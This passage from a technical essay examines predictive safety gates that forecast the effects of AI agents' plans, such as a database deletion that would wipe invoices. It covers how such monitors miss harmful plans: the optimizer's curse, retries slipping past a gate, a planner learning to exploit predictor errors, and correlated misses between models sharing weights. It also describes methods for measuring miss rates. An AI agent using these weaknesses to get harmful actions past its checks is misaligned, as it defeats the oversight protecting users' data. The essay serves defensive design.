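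They have the model write several candidate programs, run each on recorded moves that they had held back, and keep the most accurate. A forecast counts as correct only if

$$\phi\!\left(M^K(s,a)\right) = \phi\!\left(R^K(s,a)\right),$$

where $M^K(s,a)$ is the program's state after it holds action $a$ for $K$ frames from state $s$, $R^K(s,a)$ is the real game's state, and $\phi$ reads off the player's exact position on the screen.

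In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game, the selected program correctly forecast the results of 48.7% of the moves that the planner chose, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method that combines many small rules. With the program's forecasts, the planner reached five of the game's eight goals. Dong and colleagues also report clear gains in accuracy on two of the other three games and competitive results on the third, though the earlier method did better on *Alien* when the moves were random. Forecasts that are wrong half the time would be a poor check on the planner's moves, but this test gives no credit for forecasts that are nearly right.

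In the main comparison, Qwen3-Coder both wrote the program and planned the moves. The two roles shared all their weights, but the forecasts were not self-simulation in the earlier sense, because the model had to write definite rules that anyone can run on past events. If the planner's model wrote a program to forecast deletions, it would write its misreading of cascade rules into the code, and the program would predict that the invoices remain. A single record of a past deletion that removed invoices would contradict that prediction. If the records contained no such deletion, the program could match every record and still approve the command.

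Testing exposes an error but may not fix it. Dong and colleagues tried feeding the failed forecasts back to the model so it could rewrite its program, but the gains were inconsistent, so they left this step out of their planning experiments. They also gave the model facts that the records lacked, such as the positions of walls. For a database, the equivalent facts are the table definitions, and testing against the recorded deletions has to catch a misreading of them.

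A test run on a copy of the database avoids the problem, so written simulators are more useful where nobody can make a copy, such as with another company's booking system.

### When the planner misreads a correct forecast

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a predictor that was always right, an exact copy of the environment in which they could try any move before making it. Nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families played two puzzle games, navigated simulated rooms and controlled a simulated robot arm.

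Five of the nine models used the copy at least once in fewer than 30% of cases, including GPT-5 (21%) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (7%). Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost 100% of cases. With the copy available, average success fell for six models, including Llama-4-Maverick, from 35% to 27%. It stayed the same for one and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In the two puzzle games, GPT-5's success rose from 77% to 89% and from 6% to 14%. When Qian and colleagues instructed the models to simulate before acting, average success was lower on every task than without the copy.

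Part of the loss may come from the experiment's rules. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, simulated moves count towards the same limit as real ones, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer moves left. But they also found that some agents went round in loops, made new plans without acting on them, or misread the simulated result. Agents succeeded less often when they used the copy more, though this may be partly because agents simulate more on hard tasks.

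In a second set of tasks, agents answered questions about images and could ask a video generator to show what would happen. Here the forecasts were sometimes wrong, and Qian and colleagues describe how an agent can keep a false belief after checking it. An agent with a wrong guess asks for a simulation of that guess, the generator produces a plausible video of it, and the agent becomes more confident. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possible answers and choosing the one that best fits the evidence. For the delete command, that would mean predicting the state of the database with and without the deletion of the invoices, then looking for evidence that distinguishes the two.

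Chae and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of a forecast depends on how the agent uses it. On map tasks, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 11.6% of the time without a predictor. When it proposed one action, read the trained predictor's forecast and could then revise the action, it succeeded 13.4% of the time. When a separate scoring model compared the forecasts for several actions, success rose to 22.3%. The scoring method also had more actions to choose from, so the difference isn't due only to which model read the forecasts.

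Xiao and colleagues varied the judge and the predictor separately on a set of simple web tasks. With WebWorld as the predictor, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge raised the success rate from 65.5% to 67.5%. With GPT-4o as the judge, replacing GPT-5 with WebWorld as the predictor raised it from 64.5% to 65.5%. Both differences are within the margin of error, so they are not evidence that the judge matters less than the predictor.

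The loss is easy to add to the earlier calculation. If the predictor misses a share $m$ of harmful plans, and whoever reads its forecasts dismisses a share $d$ of the correct warnings, the share of harmful plans that get through is

$$m + (1 - m)\,d.$$

With $m = 10\%$ and $d = 30\%$, that is 37%, so most of the failures come from the reader. An independent predictor therefore gives little protection if its forecasts go back to the planner as advice. Suppose a predictor trained on deletion logs forecasts that 4,300 invoices will disappear. A planner that treats the invoices as safe may dismiss the forecast as an error. A separate approver built on the same base model could make the same mistake when it checks the forecast against the policy on keeping invoices. A fixed rule that compares the forecast number of invoices with the current number avoids this mistake, but it works only if the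 predictor reports the number and someone thought to write the rule.

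## What happens when the planner picks the plan its predictor likes best?

The calculations so far consider one plan at a time. An agent such as WebDreamer instead forecasts the results of several candidate plans and carries out the one with the best score. Overly optimistic forecasts then matter more than overly pessimistic ones, because they can move a bad plan to the top of the list, while a pessimistic forecast only removes one option among many. The chosen plan is therefore more likely than the others to have been overrated, even if the predictor's errors average zero over all plans.

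### Ten equally good plans

Suppose ten plans all have a true value of 0, and each forecast is off by a random error from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The agent picks the plan with the highest forecast. That plan's true value is still 0, but its forecast is the largest of ten random errors, which averages about 1.54. With 100 plans, the average rises to about 2.51, though the chosen plan is no better.

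This is the selection effect. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave it the name by which decision analysts know it in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

When plans differ in true value, choosing among them does help. Let the true values have standard deviation $\sigma_v$ and the errors $\sigma_e$, both normal and independent of each other, and let $m_n$ be the average of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws. The chosen plan is better than the average plan by

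$$\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}}\,m_n, \qquad\text{and the predictor overrates it by}\qquad \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}}\,m_n.$$

If both standard deviations are 1 and there are ten plans, each expression equals 1.09, so the forecast gain is 2.18 and the agent gets half of it. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink every forecast towards the average according to how unreliable it is, which in this case means halving it. The shrunken forecasts are right on average, and shrinking can change which plan is chosen when some forecasts are less reliable than others, but the designer has to know how reliable they are.

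Another remedy comes from reinforcement learning. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) used one set of estimates to choose an action and a separate set to value it, a technique called double estimation. For plans, one predictor would choose and another would judge the winner. If the errors of the two are equally large and have correlation $\rho$, then for the chosen plan $i^*$

$$E[e_2(i^*)] = \rho\,E[e_1(i^*)].$$

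With ten equally good plans, the second predictor overrates the chosen plan by about 1.4 if $\rho = 0.9$ and by about 0.46 if $\rho = 0.3$. The designer's only warning is the gap between the two predictors' scores, which is about 0.15 in the first case and 1.08 in the second. These correlations are illustrative, but the pattern matches an experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, in which reward models from the same pretraining run as the reward model that made the choice shared much of its overestimate.

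Rare large errors are a bigger problem for a gate than small normal ones. Suppose that one candidate plan in 50 is harmful but predicted to be safe, and that such a plan always looks best. This is plausible for the database clean-up, because if the predictor wrongly expects the invoices to survive, a single delete command looks better than any slower plan that copies them first. An agent that considers one plan then carries out a harmful one 2% of the time. With ten independent candidates the figure is 18%, and with 100 it is 87%.

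Retries have a similar effect. SafePred lets the planner try again after a rejection. If the planner keeps proposing harmful versions of its plan and each has a 10% chance of getting past the predictor, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets through within five attempts. The true figure would usually be lower, because the predictor would tend to treat similar versions alike.

### More candidates, no more gain

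*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how real and predicted gains change as the number of candidates grows, in two settings where several parties act at once. In Diplomacy, a board game, seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and the rules then resolve all the orders together. On Polymarket, an online market for bets on future events, traders can buy and sell at any time, and the trade logs don't show the offers waiting to be filled.

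A model had to predict the next Diplomacy board, or whether a Polymarket price would fall, rise or stay the same over the next hour. In one version of the task it knew what everyone would do, and in the other it knew only the agent's own moves. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 20,000 logged examples per setting and prompted two much larger OpenAI models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol. For comparison, they also used a simple baseline. In Diplomacy it assumed that every known order succeeds, and for Polymarket it was LightGBM, a conventional statistical model trained on 687,000 examples. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

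| Predictor | Diplomacy, all moves known | Diplomacy, own moves only | Polymarket, all orders known | Polymarket, own orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna, prompted | 29.1 | 6.7 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.5 | 7.5 | 54.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 59.7 | 20.1 | 66.1 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1 | 20.8 | 65.5 | 60.2 |
| Simple baseline | 51.1 | 7.7 | 68.8 | 61.4 |

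As in the text environments of the previous section, a small model trained on records beat a much stronger one that was only prompted. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GPT-6 models, which ran with low reasoning effort and had no map of the board. The Diplomacy score is also strict, since it counts the whole board as wrong if one unit is misplaced.

With more training examples, the models learned the rules but not the opponents' intentions. After training on 320,000 examples, Qwen3-1.7B predicted 88.4% of boards correctly when given everyone's orders, and 25.4% when given only the agent's orders. In the phases where units move and fight, every model without the other players' orders predicted fewer than 2% of boards correctly. These errors come from a missing fact rather than a false belief, because the opponents' orders are secret. Predicting a database's state has the same problem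 when other programs write to it while the plan runs.

The problem is smaller when the agent's own action decides the outcome. On Polymarket, knowing the other traders' orders raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B by about 22 percentage points when the agent did nothing, but by only about one point when the agent placed a large order. Running a delete command on a database with little other activity is more like placing the large order, because the result depends mainly on the command itself.

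Ni and colleagues then had an agent use the predictors to choose its moves in Diplomacy. It played one country against six controlled by DipNet, an older network trained to imitate human players. DipNet also supplied the agent's candidate orders. The predictor forecast the board after each candidate, and the agent chose the candidate whose forecast scored highest, counting its supply centres (the territories that decide the game) plus a small bonus for surviving units.

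When the predictor received the opponents' actual orders, the agent gained more centres as it considered more candidates. With ten candidates and the predictor trained on 320,000 examples, it did nearly as well as an agent that tried every candidate in the real rules engine. When the same predictor received only the agent's orders, considering more candidates gained the agent almost nothing. Ni and colleagues extended this second version to 32 candidates, and the predicted gain of the chosen orders kept growing while the real gain did not.

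Ni and colleagues also changed the agent's orders in ways that left the real next board exactly as it was. The fine-tuned models still predicted a different board in 52% and 60% of these cases, and in 33% and 29% when they also received the other players' orders. A model that has to predict the opponents' orders can apparently predict different ones for each candidate. A candidate may then win because the model happened to predict bad orders for its opponents, which may be where the overestimate comes from. Assuming the same opponent orders for every candidate might remove some of this noise, but it would not make those orders accurate.

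Forecasts of whole games can be too optimistic even when the agent does not choose among candidates. In one such test, Ni and colleagues had the agent play ten phases inside the predictor, then replayed its orders in the real engine. Success meant ending with at least as many supply centres as at the start. When the predictor did not receive the opponents' orders, the agent succeeded in 82.8% of games inside the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B but in 41.2% on replay. For GPT-6-Sol, the rates were 83.6% and 39.8%. An agent that played directly in the engine succeeded 65.0% of the time. Some of the loss is due to the replay itself, since fixed orders can't respond to what the opponents do. But when Qwen3-1.7B received the opponents' orders, the gap between imagined and replayed success was only five points (55.8% and 50.8%), so the predictor was too optimistic about the opponents. Picking the plan with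 the best forecast adds a selection effect to this optimism.

### What a shared base model would add

In these planning tests, DipNet proposed the orders and a language model predicted the results. The two shared no weights, although DipNet and the fine-tuned predictors had learned from much the same collection of human games. The selection effect can therefore occur without a shared base model.

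Sharing a base model would probably increase this overestimate, because the planner would already tend to propose plans that the predictor overrates. Suppose the planner makes ten proposals, each time thinking of ten equally good ideas and proposing the one it rates highest, and the predictor then picks one of the ten proposals. If the predictor's errors are unrelated to the planner's, it overrates its pick by 1.54, as before. If the two make identical errors, the pick is the highest-rated of all 100 ideas, and the predictor overrates it by 2.51.

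Sharing weights can also help the planner, since learning to predict Diplomacy seems to have made one model better at playing it. Ni and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to play by imitating the agent's orders in 1,000 successful games, and it succeeded in 47.5% of test games. When they started from the weights of a predictor trained on 20,000 examples, success rose to 55.0%, and with a predictor trained on 320,000 examples it reached 59.5%, close to DipNet's 61.0%. Each figure comes from 200 games, so the smaller gain could be chance. But if a designer then used the same predictor to check this player, the planner and checker would have started from the same weights. Ni and colleagues did not test such a pair.

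### Actions that only look better

Robot simulators can run the actions that a predictor preferred, which shows directly whether the preference was right. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, studied predictors that compress each camera image into a list of numbers and forecast the next list from an action. They took single recorded steps, each consisting of a starting image, an action and the image that followed. Write $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ for the two compressed images and $P$ for the predictor. The prediction error for an action $a$ is

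$$E(a) = \lVert P(z_t, a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

The recorded action led to $z_{t+1}$, so its error $E$ should be the lowest or tied for lowest. But Wang and colleagues found nearby actions with lower errors. When they ran these actions in the simulator from the same starting point, the results were farther from the recorded one. A planner that tries to reach $z_{t+1}$ by minimizing $E$ would therefore choose a worse action.

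They corrected this with an addition to the training. For each recorded step, one step of search finds a nearby action $\hat a$ that the predictor likes better, and the predictor pays a penalty of

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \text{average of } E(a) - E(\hat a)\right),$$

averaged over a batch of recorded steps. The penalty pushes it to prefer what actually happened, and it requires no new data. With two kinds of predictor and six test settings, planning success rose in all twelve combinations, by 0.2 to 13.8 points. On a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, for instance, it rose from 67.0% to 72.0%. Wang and colleagues repeated the planning with five random seeds but used one fixed, trained predictor each time, so the smallest gains may not survive retraining.

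*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) examines a small system whose planner and predictor share one internal representation, making it a miniature version of a shared base model. The task is to push a T-shaped block onto a target in a simulator. At every step, the planner proposes a sequence of 12 moves, the system varies it to make 256 candidates, and the predictor forecasts where each would leave the block. The system then takes the first move of the best-rated plan. Pandya trained the system 15 times.

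When the predictor had learned only from 164 human demonstrations, searching for the plan with the best forecast covered 43.8% of the target on average, compared with 72.1% when the same planner acted without the predictor. The search presumably did worse because demonstrations contain only moves that people chose, while the search considers many others. Pandya then added several thousand short simulated runs with random disturbances in the moves. Coverage with search rose to 78.4%, and the correlation between the predicted and true rankings of the candidate plans rose from 0.49 to 0.80. Even so, the predictor forecast an average of 10.9 pixels of progress for the selected plans, which achieved only 1.2.

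To find which part of the system was weak, Pandya kept the planner's proposals and replaced the predictor's scores with exact ones from the simulator. Coverage improved in all 15 runs, by 12.2 points on average. Using exact simulation to generate the proposals, while keeping the learned scores, produced no detectable gain. So the planner's proposals were good enough, but the system chose badly among them.

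Pandya also tried a separately trained predictor that did not use the shared representation. Coverage hardly changed (1.9 points lower, with a 95% interval from 4.7 lower to 1.0 higher), but the share of complete successes rose by 12 points. This is mild evidence for using a separate predictor, because success was a secondary measure and the separate predictor also differed in working directly from the objects' positions.

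### Asking several predictors

If several predictors score each plan, their average should contain less error. With $k$ predictors whose errors have standard deviation 1 and pairwise correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

Averaging the scores of five predictors reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.96 times that of a single predictor if the correlation between their errors is $\rho = 0.9$, and to 0.66 times if $\rho = 0.3$. An agent that picks the plan with the highest average score from ten equally good plans would then overrate it by 1.48 or 1.02 standard deviations of a single predictor's error, compared with 1.54 when it uses one predictor. Five predictors on one base model might take five times as much compute and remove only 4% of the overestimate.

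An agent can also avoid actions on which several predictors disagree. In *MOReL*, Kidambi and colleagues (2020) trained several predictors on the same records of simulated robots, each from a different random initialization. Where the predictors disagreed strongly about an action, the method assumed that it ends in failure, so the controller learned to avoid it. This protects against actions that the records don't cover, where the predictions differ, but not against errors that all the predictors learned, such as the flaws common to Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models. For example, if five predictors have all learned the cascade rules wrong, they will all predict that the invoices are safe.

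### Looking for the bad outcome

A predictor can assign some probability to a plan failing and still forecast success, because success is more likely. Many video predictors, for example, turn random noise into a video, and different noise gives a different future for the same action. A few random samples can easily miss the future in which the bag opens and its contents spill.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for the noise that produces the bad outcome. A person describes the outcome in words, such as spilled coffee beans, and a model that understands video scores how well each generated scene matches. The method adjusts the noise to raise that score, while a second term keeps the noise statistically typical so that the video stays plausible. With $f(\epsilon, a)$ for the video that noise $\epsilon$ and action $a$ produce, and $C$ for the combined score, a cautious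 planner then chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \max_{\epsilon}\, C\big(f(\epsilon, a)\big),$$

the action whose worst plausible future is least bad.

In a test on 100 recorded failures of a robot arm, the share that the predictor could foresee rose from 54% to 94%. Because all 100 were failures, the test could not measure false alarms. Seo and colleagues checked for those with a simulated car that sometimes steers the wrong way. The method found most of the possible crashes and rarely reported impossible ones, but it reported many impossible ones without the plausibility term. They also used the simulations to retrain a robot controller, giving little weight to demonstrations that had succeeded but could plausibly have failed. The controller's success rate rose from 39% to 71% in tests of 20 attempts per task.

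The method can only bring out what the predictor has already learned. A driving model that had never trained on collisions could not generate one, however strongly the search favored it. The method could be adapted to a language model that checks database commands by asking the model how a command might lead to the loss of invoices, with the bad outcomes taken from a list of safety policies. I expect this to expose many mistakes, since it directs the model's attention to the invoice table. But if the model has wrongly learned that cascade rules need a special word in the command, it may find no route to the loss, or invent a false one. Seo and colleagues tested the method only on video predictors, which take several minutes to generate one video.

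### Trying out the top-rated plans

The selection effect is strongest when a planner trains on its predictor's scores, because it then learns to produce whatever the predictor overrates. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* and largely corrected it. Their planner, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to how small language models are trained. They estimated that testing every proposal by training a model would have taken more than a million GPU-hours, so they had OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol predict how much each change would help, using the records of 100 real experiments in its prompt. The planner learned from those predictions by reinforcement learning.

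In one version, the 100 records stayed fixed. At regular points in training, Lin and colleagues executed the planner's current proposals and measured how often GPT-6-Sol had ranked a pair of them correctly. Its accuracy fell from 72% early in training to 37% at the end. Guessing gives 50%, so by then it would have been better to pick the proposal that the predictor ranked lower.

This happened even though the planner and the predictor came from different developers. A planner that doesn't share the predictor's errors at the start can still learn to find them if its training rewards it for doing so.

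In the other version, Lin and colleagues paused the training several times, ran 31 to 38 of the planner's top-rated proposals, and added the real results to the predictor's records. GPT-6-Sol's weights never changed, and its ranking accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. To check whether the new records were responsible, they had it score the same late proposals with each set of records. It ranked 46% of pairs correctly with the old records and 61% with the new ones.

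In one example, GPT-6-Sol predicted that a certain change to the training of one model family would help, but it does harm. With fixed records, the share of the planner's proposals for that family that included the change grew from about 30% to 79%. In the corrected version, the first round of real runs included seven such proposals, and five made the model worse. GPT-6-Sol then rated the change about as harmful as it was, and the share fell to 8%.

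The choice of which proposals to test affects how much the planner improves. Lin and colleagues compared testing the predictor's top-rated proposals with spending the same number of runs on proposals drawn at random from the planner's current output. They scored the final planners by how much their proposals reduced the trained models' prediction error, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Testing the top-rated proposals gave an average improvement of 17.1, testing random ones gave 10.8, and adding 100 more records from the original collection gave 14.8. In one of the random rounds, a change that happened to work on its test task misled the predictor into recommending it widely. Wang and colleagues report a similar result for robots. Collecting new data around the actions that had misled the predictor improved planning more than collecting it from random nearby actions.

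Correction with real outcomes is the only one of these remedies that can supply a fact missing from every model involved. But someone has to run the plans that look best, including those that look best only because the predictor is wrong about them. Running a bad training recipe wastes some computing time, while a delete command that might be wrong has to be tested on a copy of the database. Correction is most useful where such copies are expensive, because a company can then test only a few plans and must rely on predictions for the rest.

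## How can a designer test whether a predictor is independent enough?

A designer choosing a predictor for the database agent needs to know its conditional miss rate, the share of this planner's harmful plans that it would pass. Published scores seldom include this rate. Chen and colleagues report that SafePred labelled an agent's steps as safe or unsafe with 90.6% accuracy and raised a false alarm on 4.5% of the safe steps. If one step in ten was unsafe, those figures imply that it missed 54% of the unsafe steps. If half were unsafe, it missed 14%. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem when they tested seven models as predictors. Accuracy held up because most actions are harmless, but several models missed many more of the risky ones when they had to look beyond the current action.

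A safety score for the whole system can also mislead, because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules. Zhao and colleagues deliberately reversed the predictor's verdicts, so the gate blocked actions that looked safe and admitted ones that looked risky. The agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

### A procedure

The alternative is to test each candidate on plans that this planner wrote and that turned out to be harmful:

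1. Let the planner work on a copy of the database, run a random sample of its plans there, and count the rows in every table before and after. A fixed rule marks a plan as harmful if, for example, invoices less than ten years old have disappeared.
2. Sort the harmful plans. In ten fresh sessions, show the planner's model the command and the table definitions and ask what will happen to each table. If it is right at least nine times, the mistake was a slip. If it is right at most once, it was a misconception. Plans in between form a mixed group, and plans that the planner wrote without having seen the definitions form a group of missing facts.
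3. Freeze the plans and run every candidate predictor on all of them, in fresh sessions that don't reveal which model wrote the plan. Jin and colleagues handled wrong answers this way.
4. Run the candidates on harmless plans from the same planner, and set each one's threshold so that they all block the same share.
5. Compare the miss rates, overall and within each group.

The sample in step 1 has to include plans that nobody objected to. If it includes only plans that a reviewer stopped, it will contain only mistakes that somebody noticed, and the predictor will look better than it is.

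A leading question can spoil step 2. If the question is "Will this delete any invoices?", a model that always says yes would appear to account for cascade rules. A matched harmless case guards against this. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of its 102 dangerous tasks with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but harmless code behind the command. For the deletion, the twin would be a table definition whose rule keeps the invoice and clears its link to the customer. To show that it accounts for the rule, a model must answer differently for the two definitions.

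Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates how much step 4 matters. It describes a gate for the company's coding agent in which a quick filter looks at each risky action and a slower check, which reasons in writing, re-examines whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the agent's dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the slower check added, the gate missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. Both stages run on the same model, so two predictors with different thresholds could differ by this much without either being better at telling dangerous actions from ordinary ones.

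To find out whether a high miss rate comes from what the two models share, the designer can also test the predictor on harmful plans from other planners. If it misses about 40% of harmful plans whichever planner wrote them, it is a weak predictor. If it misses 40% of this planner's harmful plans but only 15% of the others', it has the problem that Jin and colleagues measured with their self term, and replacing it with an unrelated model of the same quality should help.

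### Why planted errors mislead

Real harmful plans are scarce. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, in which the automatic reviewer refused 7 of 10,000 actions. At that rate, collecting 100 refusals would take about 143,000 actions, and some of those refusals would be false alarms. The paper therefore measures safety on synthetic cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of those in the category closest to an agent's own overreach.

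Synthetic cases test mistakes that somebody thought of, which may differ from the planner's own harmful plans, since those looked right to the planner. Anthropic's gate missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had really attempted in employees' sessions. With nine misses in 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so the difference is probably real, though the two sets contain different kinds of harm. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the gate foresaw the effect, such as a deletion or overwritten history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

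Planted errors are still an easy way to eliminate weak predictors. A predictor that overlooks a cascade rule in such a test is unlikely to do better on the planner's own plans. A designer can conclude much less from a good score, because the model that inserted the errors knew the right answers, as in Song's experiment.

### How many plans

Suppose a predictor misses none of $n$ harmful plans. If its true miss rate were $m$, the chance of that result would be $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $m$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

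$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No misses in 30 plans is compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%, and no misses in 300 with 1%.

Telling a predictor that misses 10% from one that misses 20% takes more. If each is tested on its own set of plans, the usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, gives

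$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 199$$

plans for each predictor, where $p_1 = 0.1$, $p_2 = 0.2$ and $\bar p = 0.15$. If 5% of the planner's plans are harmful, someone has to run about 8,000 plans to find the 398 harmful ones.

These formulas treat every plan as separate evidence. But a planner that misreads cascade rules will write many harmful plans for the same reason, and a predictor will probably catch or miss them together. One hundred harmful plans that come from 20 misunderstandings, five plans each, may carry little more information than 20 plans. If the predictor misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would then be about 14% instead of 3%. Collecting plans from many databases and tasks is therefore better than collecting many plans from one.

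### Comparing two predictors on the same plans

Running both predictors on the same plans saves a good deal of this work. Plans that both catch or both miss say nothing about which predictor is better. Let $b$ be the number that only predictor A catches and $c$ the number that only B catches. If the two were equally good, each of these $b + c$ plans would be like a coin toss, so the probability of a split at least this uneven is

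$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. In the invented example of 50 harmful plans, the same-base predictor passed 29 and the other family's predictor passed 16. Suppose 13 of the plans were passed by both. The other family's predictor then caught 16 plans that the same-base one passed, and the reverse happened 3 times. The formula gives $p = 0.004$, so 50 plans are enough to detect a difference this large.

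When both predictors are tested on the same plans, the number of plans needed to distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 20% one depends on how much their misses overlap. It is about 76 if the worse predictor misses everything the better one misses, and about 202 if their misses are independent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a real comparison of this type, between the company's gate and people. In a coding study, a research vendor replaced one permission request in each of 1,053 testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. The gate blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 6 of the 116 that the gate missed, or 5%, which is the more useful comparison for a designer who wants to add a second check. Even a person and a model missed the same commands more often than they would have if their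 misses were independent. The commands were planted, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, but neither fact obviously explains the overlap.

### The options for the database

Three candidates could check the clean-up of inactive customers: a predictor on the planner's own base model in a fresh session, another developer's model, and a trial run on a copy of the data. The miss counts in this comparison are those of the invented example:

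| | Same base model | Another developer's model | Trial run on a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans passed, of 50 | 29 | 16 | 0 (see below) |
| Cost | Model calls | Model calls, a second supplier, and customer data that leaves the company | Storage, and someone to keep the copy current |
| Delay | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours |
| Main gap | False beliefs of the base model | False beliefs that both developers' models hold, and unfamiliar tools | Everything outside the copy |

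Step 1 used a copy of the live system to decide which plans were harmful, so a copy was bound to catch them all in the trial run. The perfect score therefore doesn't show how often a copy misses harm. That rate has to come from the live system's incident records, which include harm that no copy revealed.

Model calls also use compute. In the digital workflows that Zhao and colleagues tested, an agent with a predictive gate used about 850,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, 6.3 times as many as without prediction. Restoring a copy of a 200-gigabyte database takes about 17 minutes at 200 megabytes per second, but the company can reuse the copy by running the delete command inside a transaction, counting the invoices, and rolling the transaction back.

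The best evidence for trial runs comes from Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues. Caper runs each of a coding agent's shell commands in an isolated container, records the files it changed and the connections it tried to make, and has a language model judge a short report of those effects. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. When the harm was hidden in code that the command calls, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked only one of the 102 safe versions of these tasks. Giving the model predicted effects instead of observed ones also reduced harm, but it didn't reduce false alarms.

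When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor's forecasts with the results of trying each action in a sandbox, the safety score did not improve (84.7, against 85.1 with ordinary forecasts). This is compatible with Wu's result. Wu's tasks hide the decisive fact in a file, and running the command reveals it, while Zhao's sandbox checked one action at a time and the agent broke rules in later steps. A designer who runs trial copies should therefore run the whole plan.

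A trial run on a copy misses some effects. Caper cuts its container off from the network because a rollback can't recall data that has left, so it can report an attempted connection but not what the other side would have done. A deletion on the live database might also reach the accounting firm's system through a nightly export, or trigger an automatic farewell email to 1,200 customers. Other people's programs keep writing while the plan runs, and in the Diplomacy experiments of Ni and colleagues, the other players' moves made imagined plans fail. The harm may come years later, when a tax inspector asks for an invoice and the last backup that contained it has expired. A trial run answers the question of the cascade rule better than any language model, so a model's forecasts are most useful for effects that a trial run misses. The designer should weight the test set toward plans with such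 effects, taken from the incident records.

### What to show the predictor

The predictor needs the plan, the user's request, the policies and the table definitions. A program should fetch the definitions directly from the database, because the planner's summary of them may contain the planner's mistake.

A designer can also test whether the predictor should see the planner's reasons, though the evidence so far points against it. Anthropic's gate receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the gate did worse on real dangerous actions, perhaps because the agent's account biased the gate's judgement. When the gate saw only the commands, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Song found that reviewers who didn't see the original request scored 2 to 3 points higher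 with the two Gemini models and no higher with GPT-5.4, but did not test these differences for significance.

The planner's own forecast is different, because comparing it with the predictor's can locate a mistake. If the predictor writes its forecast before it sees the planner's, one might be "invoices unaffected" and the other "4,300 invoices deleted", so it is clear which fact to look up. If the predictor sees the planner's forecast first, it may adopt that version. To check how much this matters for a given model, the designer can run it on the same frozen plans with and without the reasons and apply the paired test.

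### When predictors disagree

When predictors disagree, at least one of them is wrong about something specific, and a vote discards that information. For the database, the sensible response is to hold the plan and run it on the copy. In the invented example, the two predictors agree that 18 of the 50 harmful plans are dangerous and disagree about 19. If each also raises false alarms on 3% of the 950 harmless plans, at most 57 of those need a trial run. The company then rejects the 18 plans outright, runs at most 76 others on the copy, and stops 37 of the 50 harmful ones.

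The other 13 pass because both predictors approve them. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without further checks, and a human approver who sees two favourable forecasts may do the same. So the designer should require a trial run for every irreversible command and for a random sample of the plans that both predictors approved. A sample of 100 from the group of about 906 would contain only one or two of the 13, but those would reveal mistakes that the predictors share.

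### The missing experiment

No published study seems to hold the predictors' ability fixed, vary how much pretraining they share with the planner, and measure their forecasts of agents' plans. Zhao and colleagues come closest. With Qwen3.5-27B as the planner, a gate raised the safety score by 8.3 points when the same model made the forecasts, by 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 2.7 with Gemini-3.7-Flash. This comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing a model, because the predictors also differ in ability, and the score doesn't show which harmful plans each one missed. The planner's score without any predictor also varied between 76.8 and 78.8 across the three comparisons, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

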